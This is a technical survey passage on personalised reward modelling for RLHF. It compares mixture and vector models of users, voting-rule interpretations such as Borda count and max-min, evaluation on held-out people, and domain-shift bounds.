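A single estimated vector doesn't record how much evidence lies behind it. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF; Lee and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a normal distribution instead, and compares it with K shared "bases", which are also normal distributions. Each basis has its own reward function, and the user's reward is a weighted average of these functions, as in LoRe. The shared bases are meant to let users with few labels benefit from patterns in the whole population.

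An encoder first turns each of the newcomer's labels into a normal distribution. VRF multiplies these together, so that more certain labels count for more. In one dimension, a label with mean 1 and variance 0.5 and another with mean −1 and variance 2 combine into a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4. The basis weights then depend on the squared distance between the user's distribution and each basis:

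$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_u-\sigma_k\rVert^2}{D\,\tau}\right).$$

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of user u and basis k, D is the number of dimensions, and τ is a temperature.

These formulas capture only part of the uncertainty. The two labels in the example conflict, but the combined variance would also be 0.4 if they agreed. If all the bases have the same spread, the term with the standard deviations is the same for every basis and cancels out, so a newcomer with one label gets the same weights as a newcomer with fifty if their means are equal. Conflicting labels affect the weights mainly by moving the mean to a point between the bases.

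VRF also uses uncertainty in training, by shrinking the predicted probability towards one half when the bases disagree about a pair of replies. In the earlier example with reward differences of 3 and −1 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the prediction falls from 0.55 to 0.53. This shrinkage can never change which reply is favoured, unlike the mixture, which predicts 0.47 here. At test time, VRF ranks replies by the plain weighted reward, so the shrinkage affects the ranking only through what the model learns.

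Lee and colleagues report that VRF was more accurate than VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on three datasets, for both known and unseen users. VRF also represents a new user with one pass through its encoder, whereas PAL, LoRe and PReF must run an optimisation for each user.

### Choosing between types and vectors

The number of known sources limits how many features a model can learn. Data from five countries can reveal at most five independent directions in which preferences vary, so the data couldn't determine the rest of a model with 32 features. Giving each country its own component is simpler and loses nothing. Vectors become worthwhile with dozens of raters or more, particularly if their tastes don't fall into clear groups.

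The number of labels each new user will provide matters just as much. Telling four equally common types apart takes two bits, which a few well-chosen comparisons can supply. The simulated users with 13 independent tastes needed about ten labels before a vector beat the shared reward. With dozens of labels, the advantage shifts to vectors. As labels accumulate, Bayes' rule puts nearly all the weight on the type closest to the user, and the mixture stops improving even if the user doesn't quite match that type. A fitted vector can keep moving towards the user's own tastes.

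A mixture can make predictions for a new user with no labels by weighting each component's prediction by that component's share. A vector model can do the same by treating every training rater as a component and averaging their predictions. The developer can then reweight the raters by Bayes' rule as the new user's first labels arrive, and fit the user's own vector once there are enough. The developer can estimate how many labels are enough by testing on raters held out from training.

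## Turning the component predictions into one reward

A mixture predicts how likely a new user is to prefer one reply to another, but training a chatbot requires a score for each reply. A developer can compute that score from the mixture's components in several ways, which sometimes rank replies differently.

Suppose type A makes up 70% of users and scores reply P one point above reply Q, while type B makes up 30% and scores P four points below Q. The average difference in reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours Q. The marginal probability that a newcomer prefers P is

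0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517,

which favours P. The two disagree because the logistic function flattens out. Type B's probability of choosing P is already close to zero, so however much more they disliked P, the marginal probability would stay above 0.51.

If w is the weight on type A, the marginal probability favours P when w is above 0.68, but the average reward favours P only when w is above 0.80. The two rules therefore disagree only when w is between 0.68 and 0.80, and a newcomer's first few labels may move w out of that range.

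Converting 0.517 back into a Bradley-Terry reward gives P a lead of just 0.07, but training can magnify small leads. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the best policy when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original version. The formula multiplies the reward difference by a strength setting, then multiplies the original odds of P against Q by the exponential of the result. At a strength of 10, a lead of 0.07 doubles the odds of P, while the average difference of −0.5 divides them by about 150.

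### Why averaging needs a common scale

A Bradley-Terry difference measures how consistently people choose, which depends on both how much they care and how carefully they compare. Type B's difference of 4 could reflect much stronger feelings than type A's, or equally strong feelings and more careful choices, and the comparisons would look the same either way. If the feelings are equally strong, the differences in satisfaction would be +1 and −1, and the average would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which favours P.

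*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity when scales differ between prompts, and shows that known margins in fixed reward units can resolve it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead adds two coarse quality labels to each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. It assumes that scores for a reply follow a normal distribution and that the thresholds for the two labels are fixed.

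If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, and 69% of ratings call a reply at least acceptable while 31% call it good, the reply's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 2. Collecting such labels from each type would put their rewards on one scale, provided that "good" means the same to both. Fang and colleagues did not test this, because their labels came from other reward models and language-model judges.

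### The ordering that ordinary training learns

Developers who fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's comparisons implicitly choose a way of combining the types. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score.

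Halpern and colleagues give a short derivation. At the best fit, a reply's predicted average probability of winning equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[p(a \succ b)\big].$$

The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

With only P and Q, the Borda count agrees with the marginal probability and favours P. We now add a reply R that both types like less than Q:

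| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A (70%) | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for type B (30%) | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Borda count | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Nobody's opinion of P or Q has changed, but Q now comes first because it beats R 93% of the time, while P beats R only 72% of the time. If the developer samples P and Q equally often, their order reverses once R makes up only about 8% of the sampled replies. A language model that writes many near-copies of one answer can therefore change the ranking of the others.

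The rule also rewards dishonest rating. If type A's raters reversed their choices between Q and R, P would come first again. P would also come first if the votes on each pair were replaced with the majority's choice, a common step in data preparation. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule), and P beats both Q and R. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes training losses that approximate this and other voting rules, so that the developer can choose one deliberately.

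Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using rewards estimated from the answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%.

Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Low-income students in the Pell Grant example lose because Borda count gives their strong need little more weight than a mild preference. Shirali and colleagues also describe three equally common types of reader. The first gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short summaries, and the third gives medium summaries 1 point and the rest 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points and medium ones average 1, but Borda count narrowly favours the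 medium ones.

They call this promoting mediocrity, but it is a reasonable choice when the reader's type is unknown, because a medium summary gives everyone something while a long one gives two thirds of readers nothing. The dependence on sampled replies is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with what users want. Siththaranjan and colleagues partly defend it by proving that the ordering matches the average reward if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every reply. That condition fails when a particular reply divides people, as the grant information does.

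Another defence is that no method does well in every case when raters are anonymous. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the ratio of the best possible average utility to the average a method achieves. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same consistency β. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about β/2 for large β. Ordinary RLHF does worse, with a worst-case ratio of at least about β, and the ratio can grow exponentially when the chatbot has to stay close to its original version. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves the β/2 limit. It would still choose P over Q in the two-reply example, because P wins 51.7% of the time.

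### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the scores for reply a follow a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation s_a. If Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the predicted probability of choosing a over b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right).$$

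The other version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the input affects people's choices. The researchers measure this with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. On Anthropic's data, the normal version had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 when the two were pooled. The lower pooled figure evidently reflects the conflict between the two criteria.

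A cautious developer can rank replies by a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They counted how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

| Model trained on the pooled data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
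| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since both distributional models did worse than the single score when they used the mean. Training only on harmlessness reduced the figure to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

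With types A and B, the cautious rule would choose Q, because P's lowest scores come from type B. This protects users who would strongly dislike a reply, but denies that reply to users who would have liked it.

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons don't determine the distributions completely. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Neither change affects a ranking by percentile. A bigger problem is that many datasets have only one pair of replies per prompt. A single probability then has to determine two means and two standard deviations, so the result depends on how the network generalises. The two quality labels supply the missing information, and Fang and colleagues report better results with them on four datasets in which raters disagreed.

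The method also has no types, so it can't use a newcomer's labels to infer which part of the distribution applies to them. A mixture can be cautious and still adapt to the newcomer by ranking replies by a low percentile of the components' rewards, with each component weighted by the newcomer's current weights. This requires the components' rewards to share a scale.

### Protecting the worst-off group

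MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, looks for the policy π that gives the least satisfied group u the highest possible reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term penalizes moving away from the original chatbot. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise that reward.

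In the example, P gives type B a reward of −4, while Q gives both types 0, so the rule chooses Q. Compared with P, each type B person gains four points and each type A person loses one. The groups' shares don't affect the choice, so the rule would still choose Q if type B were 1% of the population. For the same reason, evidence that a newcomer is almost certainly type A doesn't change the reply. The rule also protects a component fitted to noise as much as one that represents a real group.

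Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Only differences in reward affect choices, so adding 10 to all of type B's rewards would not change the data. P then gives types A and B rewards of 1 and 6, and Q gives them 0 and 10. Type A now gets the lower reward from either reply, so the rule chooses P. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) ranks replies the same way whatever constants we add to each type's rewards.

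Max-min can avoid this problem if the developer measures each group's gain over a common baseline, such as its average reward for the original chatbot's replies. The constants then cancel, but comparing the gains still requires a common scale.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained chatbot's answers over the original's, judging by each group's preferences. The three results columns give both groups' figures for each pair, with the majority first where the sizes differed.

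| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The single reward clearly worked badly for the minority when the minority had few raters. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its rewards from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, its advantage ranged from 1 to 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about seven points. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing rewards can make training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

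### What one policy can achieve with information about raters

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should target the average reward across types. This average gives strong preferences more influence than Borda count does. In the example, type B gets Q, and type A loses less in total. But a small group with extreme preferences, or rewards on an inflated scale, can decide the outcome for everyone. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

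Anonymous comparisons can't reveal this average, but pairs of choices by the same person help. If Δ̄ is the average reward difference and V its variance across people, the share who prefer the reply is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

For P and Q, the mean reward difference is Δ̄ = −0.5 and its variance is V = 5.25. Ignoring the variance gives a probability of 0.38 that P beats Q, while the formula gives 0.53, close to the true 0.517. Accounting for the variance lets a method learn that Q has the higher average reward even though P wins slightly more comparisons.

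In practice, the variance must be estimated from the paired choices. The approximation Shirali and colleagues use would give about 1.9 here instead of 5.25. The corrected share is then only 0.43, so the correction is too weak when types differ this much. In their simulations, making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy closer to the best one.

Given unlimited data and a label from every type on every pair, a developer can learn the best policy exactly by using only the choices on which all types agree. Suppose types A and B were equally common. Both would choose P with probability 0.731 × 0.018 = 0.013, and both would choose Q with probability 0.269 × 0.982 = 0.264. The ratio of these probabilities is e⁻³, and −3 is the sum of the two types' reward differences, so the developer can calculate the average difference from the unanimous choices. But the types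 agree on this pair only 28% of the time, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that learns the best policy must ignore disagreements.

Researchers tested the method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the result doesn't show how much discarding the pairs with disagreement would hurt.

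They instead recommend learning a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons before training the policy. This uses all the data, and a mixture already supplies the separate rewards. The method's success depends on whether the fitted components match real types.

### Asking the user or offering several replies

The chatbot can sometimes ask a question to find out a user's type instead of giving everyone the same response. Giving P to type A and Q to type B is worth 0.7 points more per user on average than always giving Q, so asking is worthwhile if the question itself lowers the user's reward by less than 0.7 points.

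If type A has weight w, the gain from learning the type is w when w is at most 0.8 and 4(1 − w) when it is higher. The gain is largest at w = 0.8, where P and Q have equal average rewards, so the best time to ask is not always when the weights are most even. At w = 0.99, the gain is only 0.04, and a question would probably annoy more people than it helped.

Another option is to show both replies. If all users chose the reply with the higher reward for their type, the gain would again be 0.7. If they chose as inconsistently as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, it would be 0.49, before subtracting the effort of reading two replies. The user's choice also provides another label for setting the weights. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

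Sometimes a single reply can offer the user the choice. A college adviser could add one line offering information about grants, which would take high-income students only a moment to read and would let low-income students ask for more.

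## How well the methods predict people left out of training

A reward built from a mixture helps new users only if the mixture predicts their choices well. To measure this, a developer needs labels from people whose choices were not used in training. Small details of the test can change the result by more than most reported gains.

### Setting out a fair test

The developer should split the data by person, as Marlin did with film ratings, rather than by comparison. A random split of comparisons mostly measures predictions for known users, which P-DPO's results showed can be far more accurate than predictions for new ones. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a better design for two sets of real raters. It trains on a "seen" half of the people and reserves some labels from each person in the "unseen" half for adaptation, including 50 pairs from each unseen rater of Reddit summaries.

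Labels used for adaptation can't also be used for scoring, so in their work on VRF, Lee and colleagues divide each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set. A report of the results should include the number of adaptation labels each person gave, because a method that needs 50 is little use for someone who gives five. Any labels the developer uses to choose the number of components or the temperature should come from a third group of people.

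All pairs from one prompt should stay together when a test person's data is divided into an adaptation set and a test set. Suppose the person ranks three replies A-B-C, and the developer turns the ranking into three pairs. If A–B and B–C go into the adaptation set and A–C into the test set, the model can work out the answer without learning anything about the person's taste on other prompts. The test prompts should also be absent from training, or the model can memorise which reply was popular.

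Accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence. If 69% of people prefer reply 1, a model that predicts 0.69 and one that predicts 0.95 are equally accurate, but the first has a log loss of 0.62 and the second has a log loss of 0.96, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

An average over all comparisons also gives more weight to people who label more, and can hide low accuracy for some people. The developer should therefore compute each person's accuracy and report the lowest scores, such as those of the bottom tenth. With few labels per person, some of these scores will be low by chance. If 100 people each have 20 test comparisons and a true accuracy of 65%, the lowest score will typically be around 40%. A developer can correct for this by using half of each person's test comparisons to find the people with the lowest accuracy, and the other half to measure that accuracy.

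### What a mixture has to beat

The most important baseline is a single population model with the same underlying language model, training data and tuning effort. An ensemble that weights every component equally shows how much of the gain comes from averaging several predictors. A static mixture weights the components by their shares in the training data, so any improvement over it must come from weights that depend on the prompt or the person. A static mixture accounted for most of MiCRo's apparent gain over a single reward.

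The score of the best component for each person, chosen with hindsight, is a rough ceiling on what finding the right type could achieve. This ceiling can easily be too high, because a component can score well by chance. If ten components guess at random on ten comparisons, the best gets 7.4 right on average. The developer should therefore choose the best component on some of the person's labels and score it on others. A weighted average can still beat this ceiling, because the components' errors partly cancel.

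### Results on simulated users

Most tests of new users have used programs instead of people. Some of these programs, such as Barreto and colleagues' users with their 13 likes and dislikes, follow fixed rules. Others are reward models or language models playing personas. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three widely used benchmarks with simulated users. In UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the users follow different quality criteria, and in PersonalLLM, each user is a different combination of existing reward models.

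Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much the users disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas | 100% | 98% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human raters | 49% | 27% |

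When users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. The most accurate method learned a shared reward and a vector for each user, and the second most accurate learned a separate reward model for each user. On the human raters, the methods performed about equally well, except that putting a few of the user's past choices into a language model's prompt did worse. Each of these raters agreed with the majority's choice 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation had less disagreement to exploit.

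The average also obscured poor results for one user in PersonalLLM, where eight reward models act as the users. This one agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared reward failed to capture its preferences, and the method with the best average captured them only partly. A separate reward model worked well for this user.

These results are for known users. Dong and colleagues tested new users only on PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 labelled pairs from each. The best method was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small network on many users to predict further choices from a few examples. Its accuracy was close to that of reward models trained on each user's full data. Giving each new user the reward model of the most similar known user was barely better than using the shared reward. This is a mixture with one component per known user and all the weight on one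 component, and there may have been too few known users to provide a close match.

Personalisation can also make a reward model less accurate on safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model already trained for both and fine-tuned it on one user's choices at a time. Its accuracy on those parts of RewardBench fell by up to 20% with the simulated users but hardly changed with the human raters. The P-SOUPS personas differ in expertise, informativeness and style, not safety, so fine-tuning probably overwrote some of what the model had learned. A mixture with fixed components should be less vulnerable, because adaptation changes only the mixture weights. Developers should still repeat the safety tests after adaptation.

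### Results on real people

Most of the evidence from real people comes from two sources, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors talk to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. In PRISM, participants from many countries talked to several language models, often about values or controversial topics, and rated the replies from 1 to 100. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) drew on both, selecting challenging comparisons that seemed suitable for personalisation.

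*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used these selections, which contain 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 720 from PRISM. Its method, also called P-GenRM, gives a language model three of a person's past choices. The model writes a description of the person and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each reply against them. The table shows accuracy and standard errors over five runs with an 8-billion-parameter model.

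| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no information about the person | 56.4 ± 2.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |
| Judge with past choices | 58.5 ± 1.5% | 56.2 ± 0.5% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona | 61.1 ± 2.0% | 54.7 ± 0.9% |
| Judge with P-GenRM's prompt, untrained | 62.2 ± 1.4% | 58.3 ± 0.5% |
| **Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model** | **67.2 ± 2.1%** | **63.3 ± 0.6%** |
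| GPO | 57.9 ± 2.2% | 57.3 ± 1.1% |
| VPL | 58.1 ± 2.6% | 58.3 ± 0.7% |
| PAL | 57.3 ± 2.5% | 56.7 ± 1.2% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe persona | 69.8 ± 2.0% | 62.8 ± 0.9% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 ± 1.9% | 65.3 ± 0.6% |
| P-GenRM, 24 combined evaluations | 75.9 ± 1.7% | 68.1 ± 0.7% |

GPO, VPL and PAL all did well on simulated users, but here they were 5 to 10 points less accurate than an ordinary reward model with no information about the person. The comparison may be unfair, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran these methods themselves and may have given each only three past choices. For GPO, that would be a tenth of the smallest number in Dong and colleagues' test.

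P-GenRM beat the ordinary model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, both about two standard errors. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the differences were 2.3 and 2.8 points. The standard errors measure variation between runs, not how much the results would change with a different set of test users.

At least some of the gain comes from knowing the person's own choices. When P-GenRM scored replies using the choices of eight similar people instead, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the ordinary model on both. Combining 16 evaluations based on the person's own choices with eight based on similar people gave the best result, 75.9%, but 32 evaluations based only on the person's own choices reached 75.6%. Using similar people's choices, the part of the method closest to a mixture, therefore added little beyond what more computation could add.

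P-GenRM's results also depended on the number of past choices. On Chatbot Arena, it reached 59.8% with one, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth made no difference. With only one or two, the ordinary model would have been better.

The description of the data doesn't say whether the 131 and 720 people were absent from training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a separate test in which reward models ranked six language models' answers to questions from new users. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those of language-model graders, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general model. With only six items to rank, the correlation moves in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM's lead of 0.019 equals one such step averaged over three categories. The test also compares rankings of language models, so it is weak evidence of how well the reward models predict one person's choices.

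Results for smaller groups were more encouraging. P-GenRM sorted the PRISM data into groups by inferred preferences. When every group counted equally, its accuracy was 65.2%, almost the same as its overall accuracy. The accuracy of the ordinary 70-billion-parameter reward model fell from 63.4% overall to 60.6%, so it was evidently less accurate for small groups.

Most of the gains seen on simulated users have not carried over to real people. Written personas improved a fine-tuned reward model only slightly on Chatbot Arena and not at all on PRISM, and personal corrections lowered accuracy in Eldagla and colleagues' test on Community Alignment. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports a similar failure on product reviews, where a reward model trained on one user's data did worse than one trained on everyone's. P-GenRM is the main exception, but its gain on people who were definitely not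 in the training data is still unknown.

Language models can't yet fill this gap by imitating people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with 530 real participants in 52 countries. The simulated users roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did. They also differed from one another far less than the real participants did.

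A method may fail on real data because people don't differ in a lasting way or because it missed the differences. Eldagla and colleagues propose checking which by planting a known difference in real data. They remove an existing preference from PRISM comparisons, then add an artificial one that is opposite for two groups of users. If a method can't find the planted difference, its failure on the original data is weak evidence that people don't differ in a lasting way. On fully artificial data, their own method identified users better than chance but matched about half of them to somebody else's tastes, so it may have missed real differences on Community Alignment too.

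### How label noise lowers the ceiling

A rule or a reward model always makes the same choice when it sees the same pair, but people don't. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability c, no model can predict that choice with accuracy above c. The person makes the same choice twice with probability

$$s = c^2 + (1-c)^2.$$

Asking people the same questions twice therefore puts limits on the ceiling. If s is the average share of choices that people repeat, and their two answers are independent, the best possible accuracy lies between s and

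$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}.$$

Dong and colleagues suggest that people probably repeat no more than 90% of their choices, which would put the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 90% and 95%. If people repeat 70%, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%. The upper limit of each range applies when every choice is equally uncertain, and the lower limit applies when people are certain about some pairs and choose at random in the rest.

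*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one reply only "slightly better" that the paper tests its models only on pairs where one reply was "much better". The PRISM selection similarly leaves out pairs with nearly equal ratings. Excluding close pairs makes the tests less noisy, but accuracy on everyday choices will be lower than the tests show.

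*DMoERM* (2024) puts the consistency of human preference labels at 60% to 75%. Its own experiment measured agreement between different annotators, which is lowered by real differences in taste as well as by noise. Such agreement doesn't limit the accuracy of a personalised model, because the model can predict different labels for people who disagree.

Noise also makes personalisation harder to learn and to detect. Suppose a random 15% of labels are reversed. The highest achievable accuracy falls to 85%, and a true advantage of ten points over the population model is measured as seven. Each adaptation label carries at most half as much information about the person as a clean label would, so the method needs at least twice as many labels. Noise may therefore explain part of the difference between simulated and real users. It can't explain why GPO, VPL and PAL did worse than an ordinary reward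 model, because all of them were scored on the same test labels.

### Real questions with generated replies

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that people posted on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each question comes with an explanation of what the person wanted and a list of points that a good answer should cover, which a language model had extracted from the explanation. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one reply that covered these points and another that avoided them. The first counts as the preferred reply, so the labels reflect how the replies were written rather than a choice by the person.

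Five annotators then scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the model rewrite any that seemed unsatisfactory. On the personal points, the preferred replies averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected replies also scored 0.3 to 0.7 lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the replies differ only in how well they suit the person. A classifier that saw only how often each reply used common function words picked the preferred one 61% to 65% of the time.

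No model passed 76% in any of the three subject areas. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. The models received no information about the person in the main test, so these scores show how far a model can get by judging general quality, not how well it personalises. When the list of points was included, Gemini-3-Flash reached 98% to 99%, which mainly confirms that the replies followed their instructions. Ma and colleagues say in one place that Gemini-3-Flash wrote the replies and in another that Qwen2.5-32B did, so the top scorer may have been judging its own text.

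Adding the person's earlier questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a profile listing the person's likely wishes usually restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. The benefit was less consistent for reward models fine-tuned for personalisation. Adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter model but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A small Bradley-Terry model without the added profile had the highest accuracy in every subject, at 69% to 71%, although Ma and colleagues write that even this version received some context about the user.

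The benchmark has only one question per person and no earlier choices between replies, so it can't test the adaptation methods that mixtures were designed for. It is better suited to testing whether a model can infer what someone wants from their earlier questions.

### New people and later purchases

Recommendation datasets cover far more real people than preference datasets do. In *HORIZON*, Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026) combined Amazon reviews from all product categories into histories for about 54 million users. They trained models on 100,000 people's activity before 2020 to predict the next product a person would review. They tested the models separately on known and new people, using activity from both before and after that date. The table shows how often the correct product was among the top ten predictions of two models that read a person's history as a sequence of products.

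| People and period | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Known people, before 2020 | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| New people, before 2020 | 26.2% | 17.8% |
| Known people, after 2020 | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| New people, after 2020 | 6.7% | 2.8% |

The two models were almost equally good for known people, but SASRec was clearly better for new ones, a difference that a test on known people alone would have missed. Part of the drop in performance for new people may reflect how the researchers chose them. They drew them only from users active after 2020, who bought from a wider range of categories and had more specialised interests.

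The change of period hurt predictions much more than the change of people. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the models identifying each product only by a number, so they can't relate a new product to similar older ones. A reward model that reads the text of a reply doesn't have this weakness, but people's tastes and the questions they ask also change. A developer should therefore test on choices that new people made after the training period.

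## How well the methods hold in new domains, and how to notice when they do not

A mixture that predicts new people well in a familiar domain may fail in a new one, such as another country or a chatbot with a different purpose. The new domain may have different shares of the known types or include a type that was missing from every source, or members of a known type may behave differently there.

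A single figure from the new domain can't distinguish these changes. In the worked example, types A and B make up 70% and 30% of users and prefer reply 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, so reply 1 wins 69% of comparisons. Suppose it wins only 41% in the new domain. Any of these changes would explain the drop:

- Type A's share has fallen to 30%.
- Half of the users belong to a new type that prefers reply 1 with probability 0.13, and the other half are split between A and B as before.
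- The shares are the same, but type A now prefers reply 1 only half the time.

Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 reproduce the 41% in every case. If type A prefers reply 1 on another prompt with probability 0.2 and type B with probability 0.7, the new weights predict 0.55. That is correct if the shares changed. If only type A's preference on the original prompt changed, the true figure is 0.35, which the old weights would have predicted. Reweighting can correct for a change in shares, as it did in the census tests, but it can make the predictions worse after any other change.

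### A bound for domains outside every mixture

The guarantee for the distribution-weighted rule covers every mixture of the known sources. Mansour and colleagues extend it to other domains by measuring how far the new domain's inputs are from the nearest mixture. If P(x) is the probability of input x in the new domain and Q(x) its probability in that mixture, the measure is

$$d_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \Big[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^{\alpha}}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

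This is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order α, which the earlier bound used to compare labelling rules. If ε is again the limit on each predictor's loss on its own source, and M the largest possible loss, some choice of the parameters z gives the rule a loss in the new domain of at most

$$\big(d_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)\;\epsilon\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}\, M^{\frac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

If a developer doesn't know P when choosing z, the bound is almost the same, but with a slightly larger number in place of ε. At order 2, d is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the new domain's inputs, and the bound is √(d × ε × M).

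Suppose all prompts are about coding, travel or grief. In source 1 the proportions are 80%, 10% and 10%, and in source 2 they are 10%, 80% and 10%. In the new domain they are 25%, 25% and 50%. The nearest mixture takes equal parts of both sources, which gives 45%, 45% and 10%, so

$$d_2 = \frac{0.25^2}{0.45} + \frac{0.25^2}{0.45} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.1} = 2.78.$$

With ε = 0.05 and M = 1, the bound is √(2.78 × 0.05) = 0.37, more than seven times the loss on the known sources.

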